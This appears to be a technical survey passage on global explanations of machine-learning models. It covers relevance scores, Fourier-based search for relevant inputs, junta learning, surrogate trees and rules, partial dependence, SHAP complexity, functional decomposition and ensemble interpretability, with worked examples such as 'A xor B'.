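We can test a set of inputs K by running the model on a random input, redrawing every value outside K, and running the model again. The global relevance of K is the probability that the two outputs are the same. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, call 1 minus this probability the relevance error.

In the model "Y = C and (A or B)", C has a global relevance of 13/16 (see the first section), so its relevance error is 3/16. A set can therefore score well even if it leaves out relevant inputs, here A and B.

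If K has relevance error e, the best rule that uses only K has an error rate between e/2 and e. Suppose that, among inputs with the same values on K, a share m gets the less common output. The best guess from K is wrong for a share m of them, while two random draws disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), which is between m and 2m. For C, the rule "Y = C" is wrong on 1/8 of inputs.

About 10,000 pairs of runs are enough to estimate global relevance to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. We can always create new pairs that agree on K, so we don't have to correct the score for chance as we would with small tables.

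### Why later inputs add more

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that global relevance never falls when K gains an input. Take all inputs with the same values on K, and let p be the share with output 1. Two of them get the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding a binary input to K splits this group in two. If a share q of the group goes into one part, and the shares with output 1 are p₁ and p₀ in the two parts, the probability rises by

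2q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)².

This is never negative, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

For a single prediction, however, keeping an input fixed can lower the probability that the output stays the same. The model "A or B" outputs 1 for A = 0 and B = 1. If we redraw both inputs, the output is still 1 with probability 3/4. If we keep A = 0 and redraw only B, the probability drops to 1/2.

When the inputs are independent, global relevance is also supermodular, meaning that an input adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller set inside it. The table shows what B adds in the model "Y = C and (A or B)".

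| Inputs already in K | Global relevance | Gain from adding B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17/32 | 1/32 |
| A | 9/16 | 1/16 |
| C | 13/16 | 1/16 |
| A and C | 7/8 | 1/8 |

Increasing returns can fail when inputs depend on each other. In the checksum example, if the model is "Y = C", adding C to the empty set raises the score from 1/2 to 1, but adding C to A and B does not raise the score because A and B already determine the output.

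### Dropping and adding inputs one at a time

Dropping inputs one by one works here too, with a required score, such as 0.8, in place of the exact test, because the score never falls when a set grows. The procedure repeatedly drops the input whose removal lowers the score least, and stops when removing any remaining input would take the score below the requirement. Removing several inputs at once would then also fail, because it would lower the score at least as much as removing any one of them.

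The paper's pseudocode stops too early, as soon as any one input is indispensable. For "Y = C and (A or B)" with a required score of 0.8, it would return all three inputs because C is indispensable, even though C alone scores 0.81.

Bassan, Huang and Katz separate global explanations from local ones using this procedure and, for the smallest set, greedy selection. The last column assumes that P ≠ NP.

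| Task | Model and inputs | Global version | Local version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a set from which nothing can be dropped | decision tree, independent inputs | polynomial | not polynomial |
| Find a set from which nothing can be dropped | network or tree ensemble, fixed data set | polynomial | not polynomial |
| Find the smallest set | network or tree ensemble, fixed data set with independent inputs | within a bounded factor | no bounded factor |

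For a decision tree, a computer can calculate the score exactly by checking every pair of leaves. For a fixed data set, it runs the model once on each row and compares every pair of rows. The type of model no longer matters, because the task is now a search through a table of the model's outputs.

In that table, as in any small sample, K scores 1 if no two rows have the same combination of values for the inputs in K, even if the model ignores all of those inputs. The procedure's answer is correct for the rows in the table, but we may learn little from it about how the model behaves elsewhere.

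A set from which no input can be dropped also need not be the smallest such set, or the only one. The minimal determining set is guaranteed to be unique only for exact explanations. Suppose a model outputs the majority vote of 41 binary inputs. By symmetry, all sets of 21 inputs have the same score. If a set must reach that score, all 269 billion sets of 21 inputs qualify, and removing any input from one of them makes it fall short.

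### What the bounded factor depends on

For the smallest set, the guarantee requires both a fixed data set and independent inputs. Inputs in real data sets are almost never exactly independent. Exact independence requires every combination of input values to occur, which takes at least 1,048,576 rows for 20 binary inputs. In general, n binary inputs require at least 2ⁿ rows, so even the trivial answer of all n inputs is at most log₂(number of rows) times as large as the smallest set.

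The factor in the theorem depends on two quantities. One compares each input's gain when added last with its gain when added first. The other is the logarithm of the full score divided by the lowest score of any single input.

The comparison of gains divides by the gain from adding an input first, which can be zero. Bassan, Huang and Katz try to avoid this by first removing every input with no gain of its own, on the grounds that the model ignores such inputs. But the model "A xor B" uses both inputs even though neither has any gain of its own, so the proof does not cover such models.

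Greedy selection can return far more inputs than necessary when some inputs matter only in combination. Suppose a model outputs A xor B unless ten other inputs are all 1, in which case it outputs 1. The exception applies to one in 1,024 combinations of input values, so A and B together have a global relevance above 0.999. Adding any of the ten other inputs raises the relevance slightly, while adding A or B without the other doesn't raise it at all. If relevance is computed exactly and must reach 0.999, greedy selection adds all ten before A and B, and returns 12 inputs instead of two. With 100 other inputs instead of ten, it would return 102.

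The contrast with local explanations is clearest for decision trees with independent inputs. For networks, the local and global results use slightly different scores. The local hardness proof uses a data set with a single row and takes the values outside K from that row, even if the row differs on K from the input being explained. The global algorithm compares only rows that agree on K.

### Turning agreement into a sum of squares

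Koriche and Bounia's method can find inputs that matter only jointly. It treats the model's output as +1 or −1 and writes the model as a sum of simple terms, called its Fourier expansion. Let a, b and c be +1 when A, B and C are 1, and −1 when they are 0. Then "Y = C and (A or B)" becomes

f = (−1 + a + b + 3c − ab + ac + bc − abc) / 4.

The coefficient of c is 3/4 and the other seven are each 1/4 or −1/4. The squares of all eight add up to 1, as they do for every model with outputs +1 and −1.

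Let W(f_K) be the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that use only inputs in K, including the constant term. Koriche and Bounia prove that, for independent inputs,

relevance error of K = (1 − W(f_K)) / 2.

For C, the terms are the constant and c, so W(f_K) is 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8 and the error is 3/16, as before.

To prove this, let x and z be the two inputs. The product f(x)f(z) is 1 when the outputs agree and −1 when they differ, so the error is (1 − A)/2, where A is the product's average. Redrawing an input outside K makes every term that contains it average to zero, so A is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms inside K.

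The identity also explains the increasing returns. The term ab counts only when both A and B are in K, so a new input adds more terms when K already contains more of the inputs it is paired with.

When an input is not equally likely to be 0 and 1, the method replaces +1 and −1 with a function of the input that averages to 0 and whose square averages to 1. For an input that is 1 in a tenth of cases, the function equals 3 when the input is 1 and −1/3 when it is 0. An input with k possible values needs k − 1 such functions.

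### Finding the large terms

A model with 40 binary inputs has 1.1 trillion terms, too many to calculate one by one. But because the squares of their coefficients add up to 1, at most 100 terms can have a coefficient of 0.1 or more. The method searches for the terms with large coefficients using an extended version of an algorithm that Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published in 1993.

The algorithm goes through the inputs in a fixed order and splits the remaining terms by whether they contain each input. In the example, the squared coefficients of the four terms without A add up to 3/4, and those of the four terms with A add up to 1/4. If the cut-off is 0.3, the algorithm drops all the terms with A. It then splits the rest by B, keeps the constant and c (5/8), and drops b and bc (1/8). Splitting by C leaves only c.

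The algorithm can estimate a group's total without calculating the individual terms by running the model on pairs of rows. The two rows in a pair have the same values for all the inputs the algorithm has not yet sorted by, and independently drawn values for the rest. The algorithm then averages the product of the two outputs and the matching parts of the terms. This requires querying the model, because two random rows of a table would almost never agree on so many inputs.

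The surviving terms may still involve many inputs. To find the best set of at most k inputs, the method first computes a total for each input by adding up the squared coefficients of the terms that contain it and have at most k inputs. It discards inputs with a very small total. If the permitted loss in relevance is ε, at most 63k²/(8ε) inputs remain, however many the model has. The method then tries every set of at most k remaining inputs, without querying the model again, and chooses the one with the largest W.

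With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the result has a relevance error at most ε above that of the best set of k inputs.

### Where the exponential cost lies

The running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, in (ck/ε)^k, and in the logarithm of the inverse of the permitted failure probability. Here k is the size of the explanation and c is the largest number of values any input can take. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k, c and 1/ε together.

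In the experiments, going from 8 to 128 binary inputs multiplied the number of queries by 18. Allowing one more input in the explanation multiplied that number by about 4.2. For explanations with two inputs, going from two to six values per input multiplied it by 101.

This does not contradict the finding that searching a table for a small determining set is W[2]-complete, because the table problem allows arbitrary dependencies between inputs and requires an exact answer. The method also does not solve SAT. In the earlier model "φ(x) and y", y may matter for only one setting of x in a trillion, so leaving it out barely reduces relevance, and the method may omit it. Proving that a model never uses an input still requires the exact test.

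### The synergy trap

Koriche and Bounia built a family of models on which greedy selection fails. One version has 16 inputs, of which only A, B and D are relevant. It outputs 1 if D is 1, and otherwise outputs A xor B.

| Inputs in K | Relevance error |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| A, or B | 3/8 |
| D | 1/4 |
| D and A, or D and B | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1/4 |
| D, A and B | 0 |

With nothing held fixed, the output is 1 with probability 3/4, so two random outputs differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. When D is in K, the error is zero in the half of cases where D is 1. In the other half, the output is A xor B and two draws differ half the time, so the overall error is 1/4. Adding A to K does not reduce the error, because A xor B is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

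Greedy selection therefore picks D, finds that no other single input lowers the error, and stops with an error of 1/4. Forcing it to continue would help only a little, because all 15 remaining inputs look equally useless. It would choose the next one at random, with a 2 in 15 chance of picking A or B.

The trap's Fourier expansion has four terms: the constant, D alone, A and B together, and all three together. Each has a coefficient of 1/2 or −1/2, so the last two terms show A and B as clearly as the second shows D.

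In tests with 16 inputs and explanations of at most k inputs, with k up to five, Koriche and Bounia's method found the right set in all 40 runs. Greedy selection ended with an error of 1/4 in 28 of the 30 runs with k ≥ 3. On plain parities of two or more inputs, greedy selection found the right set in 7 of 120 runs, while the Fourier method found it every time.

### Nine trained networks

The two methods were much closer on networks trained on real data. Koriche and Bounia took nine public data sets, turned every input into a yes-or-no test, and trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on each. The networks had 8 to 20 inputs. On each network, both methods searched six times for the best set of each size, from one to five inputs.

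The Fourier method found an optimal set in 246 of 270 runs, and greedy selection did so in 211. The error was never more than 0.004 above the lowest possible with the Fourier method, and never more than 0.018 above it with greedy selection. Greedy selection took a fraction of a second, while a run of the Fourier method with k = 5 took between 4 and 41 minutes on the five data sets in the paper's main table.

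The Fourier method also returned the same set every time for each network and size, while greedy selection did so in only 24 of 45 cases. Part of this difference must come from the number of queries. Greedy selection used at most 2 million per run and the Fourier method used up to 40 billion, so greedy selection's estimates were much noisier. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of queries.

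Neither method is necessary for networks this small. With 20 binary inputs, the complete table has only about a million rows, and Koriche and Bounia went through it to calculate the true optimum for comparison. The Fourier method makes about 35 billion queries for the same 20 inputs with k = 5. At these settings, it makes more queries than the full table has rows for any model with up to 35 binary inputs.

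The formal guarantee is also weak at the chosen tolerance, ε = 0.35. The relevance error of a model with two outputs is never above 0.5, even for the empty set. For four of the nine networks, the best set of five inputs has an error above 0.15, so any set would be within 0.35 of it and satisfy the guarantee. The number of queries grows with 1/ε⁴, so a tolerance of 0.05 would take 2,401 times as many queries and extend the 41-minute run to about 68 days. Even the published runs used only a hundredth of the samples that the proof requires, though their results were far better than the guarantee.

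With about 60 inputs, a run takes several hours. The guarantee also becomes trivial, because no set of k inputs improves on the empty set by more than ε. The squared coefficients are spread over so many inputs that none passes the pruning step.

A good score for five inputs can still leave much of the model unexplained. For the network trained on final tic-tac-toe positions, the best five squares have a relevance error of 0.249, so even the best rule based on them is wrong on at least 12% of boards. The best three squares, the centre and two corners, have an error of 0.326.

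Many of those boards could never occur in a game, because the method draws each square independently, so X can occupy all nine squares or none. The problem is more serious for the network trained on COMPAS data, which describe criminal defendants in the United States. The best three inputs are whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are in the age category "less than 25". Drawing these inputs independently creates people who are both over 31 and under 25, and the network's outputs for them affect the score.

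Koriche and Bounia mention that Heidari and Khardon extended the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm in 2025 to certain distributions with dependent inputs, known as Bayesian networks. Nobody has yet turned that extension into a method for finding explanations.

### When only random examples are available

A model that depends on only k of its n inputs is called a k-junta. In the 1990s, Avrim Blum and Pat Langley asked how fast an algorithm can learn a k-junta from random inputs and their outputs. Finding those k inputs is much harder when the algorithm can't choose which inputs to test.

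The difficulty is finding the right k inputs among all the possible sets of k, not a shortage of data. According to *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008), a number of examples proportional to k log n + 2^k is enough in principle, where n is the total number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs and k = 10, that expression is about 1,100.

Trying every set of k inputs out of n takes about n^k steps. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) reports that, for uniformly distributed inputs, the best algorithms have reduced this first to about n^(0.7k) and then to about n^(0.6k). For 1,000 inputs and k = 10, the faster time is still about 10¹⁸ steps. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) gives the best known time as about n^(0.8k) when random errors affect the outputs.

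*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that queries reduce the time to a polynomial in n and 2^k. The search starts with two settings of the inputs that give different outputs, and changes half of the differing values in one setting to match the other. The output of this mixture must differ from that of one of the originals, so the search continues with that pair, which differs in half as many places. With 1,000 inputs, about ten queries narrow the difference to a single input, which must be relevant. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (2017) gives a randomized method that chooses all its queries in advance. For a fixed probability of failure, it needs on the order of k·2^k·log n + k²·2^k queries.

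Some juntas are easy to learn even from random examples. If changing an input from 0 to 1 never lowers the output, each relevant input is individually correlated with the output. Parities without errors are also easy, because each example gives a linear equation. *Learning symmetric k-juntas in time n^o(k)* (2005) gives a faster method for juntas whose output depends only on how many of the k inputs are 1. For juntas in general, there is evidence, but no proof, that the time must grow like n raised to a constant multiple of k.

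A trained model is rarely an exact junta, since nearly every input usually has some small effect. The realistic task is to find the k inputs that come closest to determining the output. Koriche and Bounia build on earlier work that used queries to solve a similar problem for uniformly distributed inputs. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* lists the best possible running time without queries as an open problem. A regulator who receives only a log of a bank's past decisions therefore has a harder task than one who can run the bank's model on invented applicants.

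The difficulty of learning from random examples may also explain why greedy selection did so well on the nine networks. Beretta (2025) notes that neural networks trained by gradient descent need about n^k steps to learn a parity of k inputs when some outputs are wrong, so ordinary training may seldom produce a network that relies on a large hidden parity. But a developer could hide a dependency from a greedy search by setting the weights for such a parity by hand.

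## Summarising how the output depends on the inputs

A complete list of a model's relevant inputs doesn't show how the output depends on them. An exact rule for this dependence may be too long to read, so most tools produce a shorter summary.

In the results below, the only target is a trained model's output. The summaries are usually approximate, and they depend on a distribution of inputs, because tools make them by averaging over a set of inputs or fitting something to it.

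### Surrogate trees and rules

A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the one being explained. A surrogate tree is a decision tree trained on the original model's outputs for many inputs, instead of on the true answers. The tree's fidelity is the share of new inputs on which it agrees with the model.

If all four settings of A and B are equally likely, the best surrogate for "A xor B" that uses only one input is right half the time, no better than a constant. A tree of depth two is exact, because it can test A and then B on both branches. But the usual training methods choose tests greedily, from the top down, and can miss this tree because neither A nor B improves the predictions on its own. If the data also contain 38 irrelevant inputs, the input that the tree tests first depends on chance variation in the sample. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) explains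 that practical methods are usually heuristic because building an optimal tree is NP-complete, although exact algorithms have improved.

A more expressive surrogate can be shorter. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) splits the input space into boxes and fits a weighted sum of the inputs within each box. For "A xor B", one split on A is enough, since the output is B when A is 0 and 1 − B when A is 1. The difficulty is the number of boxes, since splitting each of 20 inputs once gives about a million. In the paper's experiments, the explanations got worse on data with more inputs.

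Other surrogates consist of rules, such as "if A and not B, output 1; if B and not A, output 1; otherwise output 0". *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) assembles rules from explanations of single predictions. The program records which inputs mattered for each prediction in a sample and looks for combinations that often matter together. For each combination, it draws the smallest box around the matching samples and splits the box if it contains too many samples with a different prediction. In data about blood donors, one box covers people with a recency between 1 and 4 and an amount between 1,250 and 8,500. Choosing the fewest boxes that cover all the samples is the NP-hard set cover problem, so the program chooses greedily.

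### How closely surrogates match their models

In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) measured the fidelity of surrogate trees on five public data sets about credit and income. For each data set, they trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, on 70% of the rows. They then trained a surrogate tree of depth three, which has at most eight leaves, on 70% of the remaining rows and measured its fidelity on the rest.

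| Data set | Rows | Fidelity | Share of the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.983 | 0.93 |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | 0.921 | 0.76 |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 30,000 | 0.921 | 0.78 |
| Australian Credit Approval | 690 | 0.905 | 0.56 |
| South German Credit | 1,000 | 0.767 | 0.70 |

The last column gives a rough baseline for the fidelities. If a model gives the more common answer about as often as it occurs in the data, a surrogate that always gives this answer agrees with the model about that often without explaining anything. The 0.983 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the 0.767 is only slightly better than this baseline. The South German result is also uncertain, because it is based on about 90 rows.

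Fidelity improves slowly as trees get larger. On the income data, it rose from 0.921 at depth three to 0.940 at depth four and 0.948 at depth five. A depth-five tree can have four times as many leaves as a depth-three tree, but it disagreed with the model only about a third less often.

The remaining disagreements can be as large as the effect someone wants to measure. State and colleagues used the income trees to estimate how often changing only a person's recorded sex would reverse the prediction. They got 6.9% of cases at depth three, 5.2% at depth four and 4.8% at depth five. But even the largest of these trees disagrees with the XGBoost model on 5.2% of inputs. Running the model itself twice for each person, once with each recorded sex, would be more reliable.

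Rule sets show a similar trade-off. Müller and colleagues tested their method on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 data sets, using the F1 score, which reflects both wrong answers and inputs that no rule covers. The average score was 0.93 with about four rules for the blood donors, but only 0.55 with about 19 rules for a task with four types of vehicle. On a set of credit data, their method scored 0.86 with 14 rules, while a version of an older method with no limit on the number of rules scored 0.89 with 68. The number of rules also varied widely between networks that were about equally accurate on this data, so a short explanation for one network does not mean that another will have one.

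A language model can also write the surrogate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure. They deliberately added errors to some copies, for a total of 32 models. GPT-6 Astra could run each model on inputs it chose but could not see inside it. GPT-6 Astra then had to write a surrogate formula made of straight lines, bends and products of two inputs. For comparison, an analyst fitted a formula with a smooth curve for each continuous input and only two products.

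| | GPT-6 Astra | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Number of terms | 128 (median) | 42 |
| Share of the variation in the models' outputs reproduced | 97.6% | 95.9% |
| The same share for neural networks | 94.1% | 92.5% |

The longer formula is more faithful, but few clinicians could take in its 128 terms. Liu and Yang describe it as something to test rather than read at a glance. For the neural networks, its average error was 0.27 in log-odds, enough to change a predicted risk from 50% to 57%.

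A surrogate can also imitate a model well for one group and poorly for another. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income, and then imitated it with a single weighted sum of the inputs. The sum reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs in those areas, but only 29% in the tenth of areas with the lowest incomes. Because a global surrogate can smooth away differences between regions, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging the regions where it is unreliable.

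A surrogate with high fidelity to a network may also still be a poor model of the world. In a test on medical costs, Eshbaugh's weighted sum accounted for 92% of the variation in a network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network itself accounted for 87% of the variation in actual costs, and a weighted sum fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%. This is a problem for someone who wants to learn about medical costs, but not for someone who only wants to know what the network does.

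Surrogates are useful because people can read them and programs can analyse them. For example, a program can search a small tree for every change that would turn a rejection into an approval, which may be infeasible for the original model. But the results describe the surrogate and may not hold for the original model. A small tree is therefore a good source of guesses to check on the model, but weak evidence that the model never does something.

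### Using a tree without writing it out

If a small tree is too inaccurate, a much larger one may be faithful but unreadable. A tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves, yet any one input passes through at most 30 tests. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, use this to avoid building the whole surrogate tree. Their algorithm works out a test only when someone asks for that part of the tree, so the computation needed to follow a path depends on the tree's depth rather than its size.

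At each point, the algorithm picks the input that, once fixed, makes the output least sensitive to random changes in the others. This criterion works for "A xor B", where the usual one fails. If each input flips with probability 10%, the output changes when exactly one of A and B flips, which happens 18% of the time. Once A is fixed, the output changes only 10% of the time. Fixing an irrelevant input leaves the probability of a change at 18%, so the algorithm picks A or B first.

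The input variables tested along a path through the tree explain a single prediction. For most inputs, these variables nearly determine the output, and their number is polynomial in the average size of the model's smallest exact explanations of single predictions. The explanations are consistent with each other because all the paths belong to one tree. The tree's top few levels also give a rough picture of the whole model.

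But nobody reads the whole tree, so the method does not give a complete global explanation. Reading a thousand paths out of a billion cannot show that an input never matters. The guarantees also assume binary inputs that are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, although Blanc and colleagues write that parts of the approach extend beyond this case.

### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one input changes. To draw the plot for age, one sets the age to 20 in every row of a data set, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs, then repeats this for 21, 22 and so on. With 1,000 rows and 20 values per input, plots for 100 inputs take two million runs.

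For "A xor B" with all settings equally likely, the average output is 0.5 whether A is 0 or 1, so the plot for A is flat, and so is the plot for B. Someone who saw only these two plots would conclude that neither input matters. Drawing a separate line for each row would reveal the problem, because the output rises with A in rows where B is 0 and falls in rows where B is 1.

The plot also depends on the data, even when the model stays the same. If B is 1 in only a tenth of the rows, the average output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as A goes from 0 to 1. The plot then suggests the rule "Y = A", which is right only for the 90% of rows where B is 0.

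A plot of two inputs at once shows "A xor B" exactly, since it has a separate average for each of the four combinations of A and B. But 100 inputs have 4,950 pairs, and with 20 values for each input and about 1,000 runs per average, plotting them all would take about two billion runs. Even then, if the output were the parity of three inputs, every plot would be flat.

When inputs depend on each other, setting one of them by hand can create impossible rows, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and partial dependence still includes these rows in its average. Bastian and Rabitz (2018) show in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* that partial dependence also loses information about the model when inputs are correlated.

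### Averaged SHAP scores

SHAP gives each input a score, and the scores add up to the difference between one prediction and the model's average output. If we learn the input values one at a time, the expected output can change after each. An input's score is the change from learning its value, averaged over all possible orders.

For "A xor B" with A = 0 and B = 1, the expected output starts at 1/2, stays there after the first value and rises to 1 after the second. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 1/4.

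People usually summarise a whole model by averaging the absolute size of each input's scores over many predictions. The table compares A's scores in "A xor B" with its scores in a model that outputs the average of A and B.

| A | B | A xor B | Score of A | Average of A and B | Score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
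| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The average size of the scores is 1/4 for both A and B in both models. This summary correctly shows that both inputs matter, which the partial dependence plots did not show, but it is the same for two very different rules. Plotting the individual scores against A would distinguish the rules, because in the second model the score always rises with A.

SHAP scores can be hard to compute exactly. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that for independent inputs, computing the scores is as hard as computing the model's average output. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who has the scores can work out the average. To recover the scores from averages, they compute the average output under several altered versions of the input distribution and solve a system of linear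 equations.

Computing the average output is easy for a decision tree or a weighted sum, but #P-hard for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. This is because the average of the curve's values depends on how all the inputs combine.

SHAP scores are harder to compute when the inputs depend on each other. In a naive Bayes distribution, all the inputs depend on one common variable and are otherwise independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that even this simple dependence makes SHAP scores intractable for trivial classifiers, and therefore for linear regression too. If the distribution is just the rows of a data set, computing the scores is #P-hard, so under standard complexity assumptions no polynomial-time method can compute them exactly, even for decision trees.

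These results for dependent inputs use the original definition of SHAP, in which learning one input's value changes what we expect of the others. This version can give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Suppose the model is "Y = C", C always equals A xor B, and the input is A=0, B=1, C=1. Then C gets a score of 1/3, and A and B get 1/12 each. The model "A xor B" gets exactly the same scores, because the two models agree on every input that can occur.

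The "interventional" version instead draws the unknown values independently of the known ones. It gives C the whole 1/2 in the model "Y = C", and splits the 1/2 equally between A and B in the model "A xor B". So it describes what the model uses, but it requires running the model on rows that never occur. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that this version takes polynomial time for decision trees, and for sums of trees with a numerical output, even under some distributions with dependent inputs. For neural networks and ensembles of classification trees, computing it is hard even if the inputs are independent.

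The scores are hard to compute exactly, but if the output is between 0 and 1, one can estimate an interventional score by drawing random orders and random values for the unknown inputs. About 40,000 pairs of model runs give the score to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. For most uses, the information lost by averaging is a larger problem than the difficulty of computing exact scores.

### Main effects and interactions

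Functional decomposition writes a model as a sum of a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₙ(x₁, …, xₙ).

If the inputs are independent, the constant is the average output, and an input's own term, its main effect, is its partial dependence curve minus that constant. To get the term for a pair, one takes the average output for each combination of the two values and subtracts the constant and both main effects. For "A xor B", this gives

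1/2 − 2(A − 1/2)(B − 1/2).

Both main effects are zero, and the interaction accounts for all the variation in the output. For independent binary inputs, the terms are the same as those of the Fourier expansion in the previous section.

The full sum is exact, but it has 2ⁿ terms for n inputs. With 100 inputs, it has 100 main effects, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and about 10³⁰ terms in total. A usable decomposition has to keep only the low-order terms, which works only if the remaining terms are small.

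Bastian and Rabitz defend this assumption, reporting that terms with at most three inputs are enough in most applications, especially for physical systems, where each input is a meaningful quantity such as a temperature. The stroke models are consistent with this, since the analyst's formula reproduced 95.9% of the variation with only two interactions. There is less reason to make the assumption when each input means little by itself, like a pixel in an image.

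Parity is the worst case for the assumption that terms involving many inputs are negligible. For the parity of 40 independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, every term involving 1 to 39 inputs is zero, so a decomposition that stops at triples contains only the constant 1/2.

How well a short decomposition works can depend as much on the distribution of inputs as on the model. Bastian and Rabitz work out the terms for a product of independent inputs. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the product is an "and", which outputs 1 only when all of them are 1. With ten inputs that are each 1 in 99% of cases, main effects account for 95.5% of the variation in the output, because there is rarely more than one zero. If each input is 1 in half of the cases, main effects account for 1%, and all the terms involving up to three inputs together account for only 17%. A short decomposition that works on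 ordinary data may therefore fail when the data change.

Rewriting a formula can also hide interactions. For example, "A xor B" equals g(A + B), where g(0) = 0, g(1) = 1 and g(2) = 0. Andrey Kolmogorov proved that addition and functions of one variable are enough to write any continuous function of several inputs between 0 and 1. But the functions in such formulas are usually so jagged that Bastian and Rabitz consider them of limited use.

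### Models built from simple parts

Some developers avoid the problem by training a model with no interactions. An additive model adds up one curve per input, so the curves are a complete global explanation if the output is the sum itself. If the model instead compares the sum with a threshold to give a yes-or-no answer, the curves still describe it completely, but some questions about it become hard to answer. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) find that the difficulty depends on what values the inputs can take and how the model computes its curves.

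| Inputs and curves | Is an input irrelevant to the yes-or-no answer? | SHAP scores for the sum | SHAP scores for the yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few possible values, any curves | coNP-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Real numbers, smooth curves | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Real numbers, curves from networks or tree ensembles | coNP-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

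If an input has only a few possible values, a computer can list the height of its curve at each one. It cannot do this for a real-valued input, and if a neural network computes the curve, even finding its average height can be hard. But checking that an input is irrelevant gets easier when inputs are real-valued and curves are smooth, for the same reason as in the earlier weighted-threshold example.

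Combining a few simple models can also make explanation hard. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several models vote on the output. Checking whether a given subset of the input values guarantees the prediction takes polynomial time for one decision tree or linear model, but is coNP-complete for an ensemble of either kind.

An ensemble of just two linear models can be hard to explain. Suppose one model outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs is at least T, the other outputs 1 when the same sum is at most T, and the ensemble outputs 1 only if both do. The ensemble then outputs 1 exactly when the sum equals T, so finding out whether it ever outputs 1 means solving the subset sum problem. As before, this example is hard only if the weights have many digits.

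Bassan, Amir and colleagues prove that several kinds of explanation are tractable for a model made of a few decision trees, but that a model made of many is hard to explain even if every tree is tiny. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, which a computer can go through, while 100 such trees can have 10²⁰⁰.

This also limits what can be proved about a surrogate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that approximate a model from those that must match it on every input of interest. An exact match is easy to check between two single trees, but harder when the model is a majority vote of small trees, because such a vote can express any "or of ands" with three inputs per condition. Each condition becomes one small tree, and enough extra trees that always vote 1 are added so that one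 true condition makes the majority vote 1. Proving that such a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so even the one-leaf surrogate "the output is always 1" can be infeasible to verify.

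## Explaining a large neural network through its internal parts

We learn little about a language model from a list of its relevant inputs. The inputs are a long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible sequences of 1,000 tokens. Every position in the sequence is probably relevant in the exact sense, but the 212th token may be "not" in one prompt and a comma in the next, and the effect of "not" depends on the words around it.

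Two methods from 2025, SPEX and ProxySPEX, still explain the model through its inputs, but look for interactions between the parts of a single prompt. They hide different combinations of words or sentences, run the model on each version, and work out which combinations affect the output. A prompt with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ possible interactions. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and searches for those in the Fourier expansion. ProxySPEX also assumes that a large interaction between several parts usually comes with effects of smaller groups within it. It fits many small decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from them. "A xor B" violates the second assumption. Even when both assumptions hold, the result is a local explanation, because it describes one prompt.

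To explain more than single prompts, many researchers study the network's internal parts, which is called mechanistic interpretability. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something, and for circuits, which are subnetworks that carry out a particular behaviour. A feature often involves several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three neurons, where the first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread".

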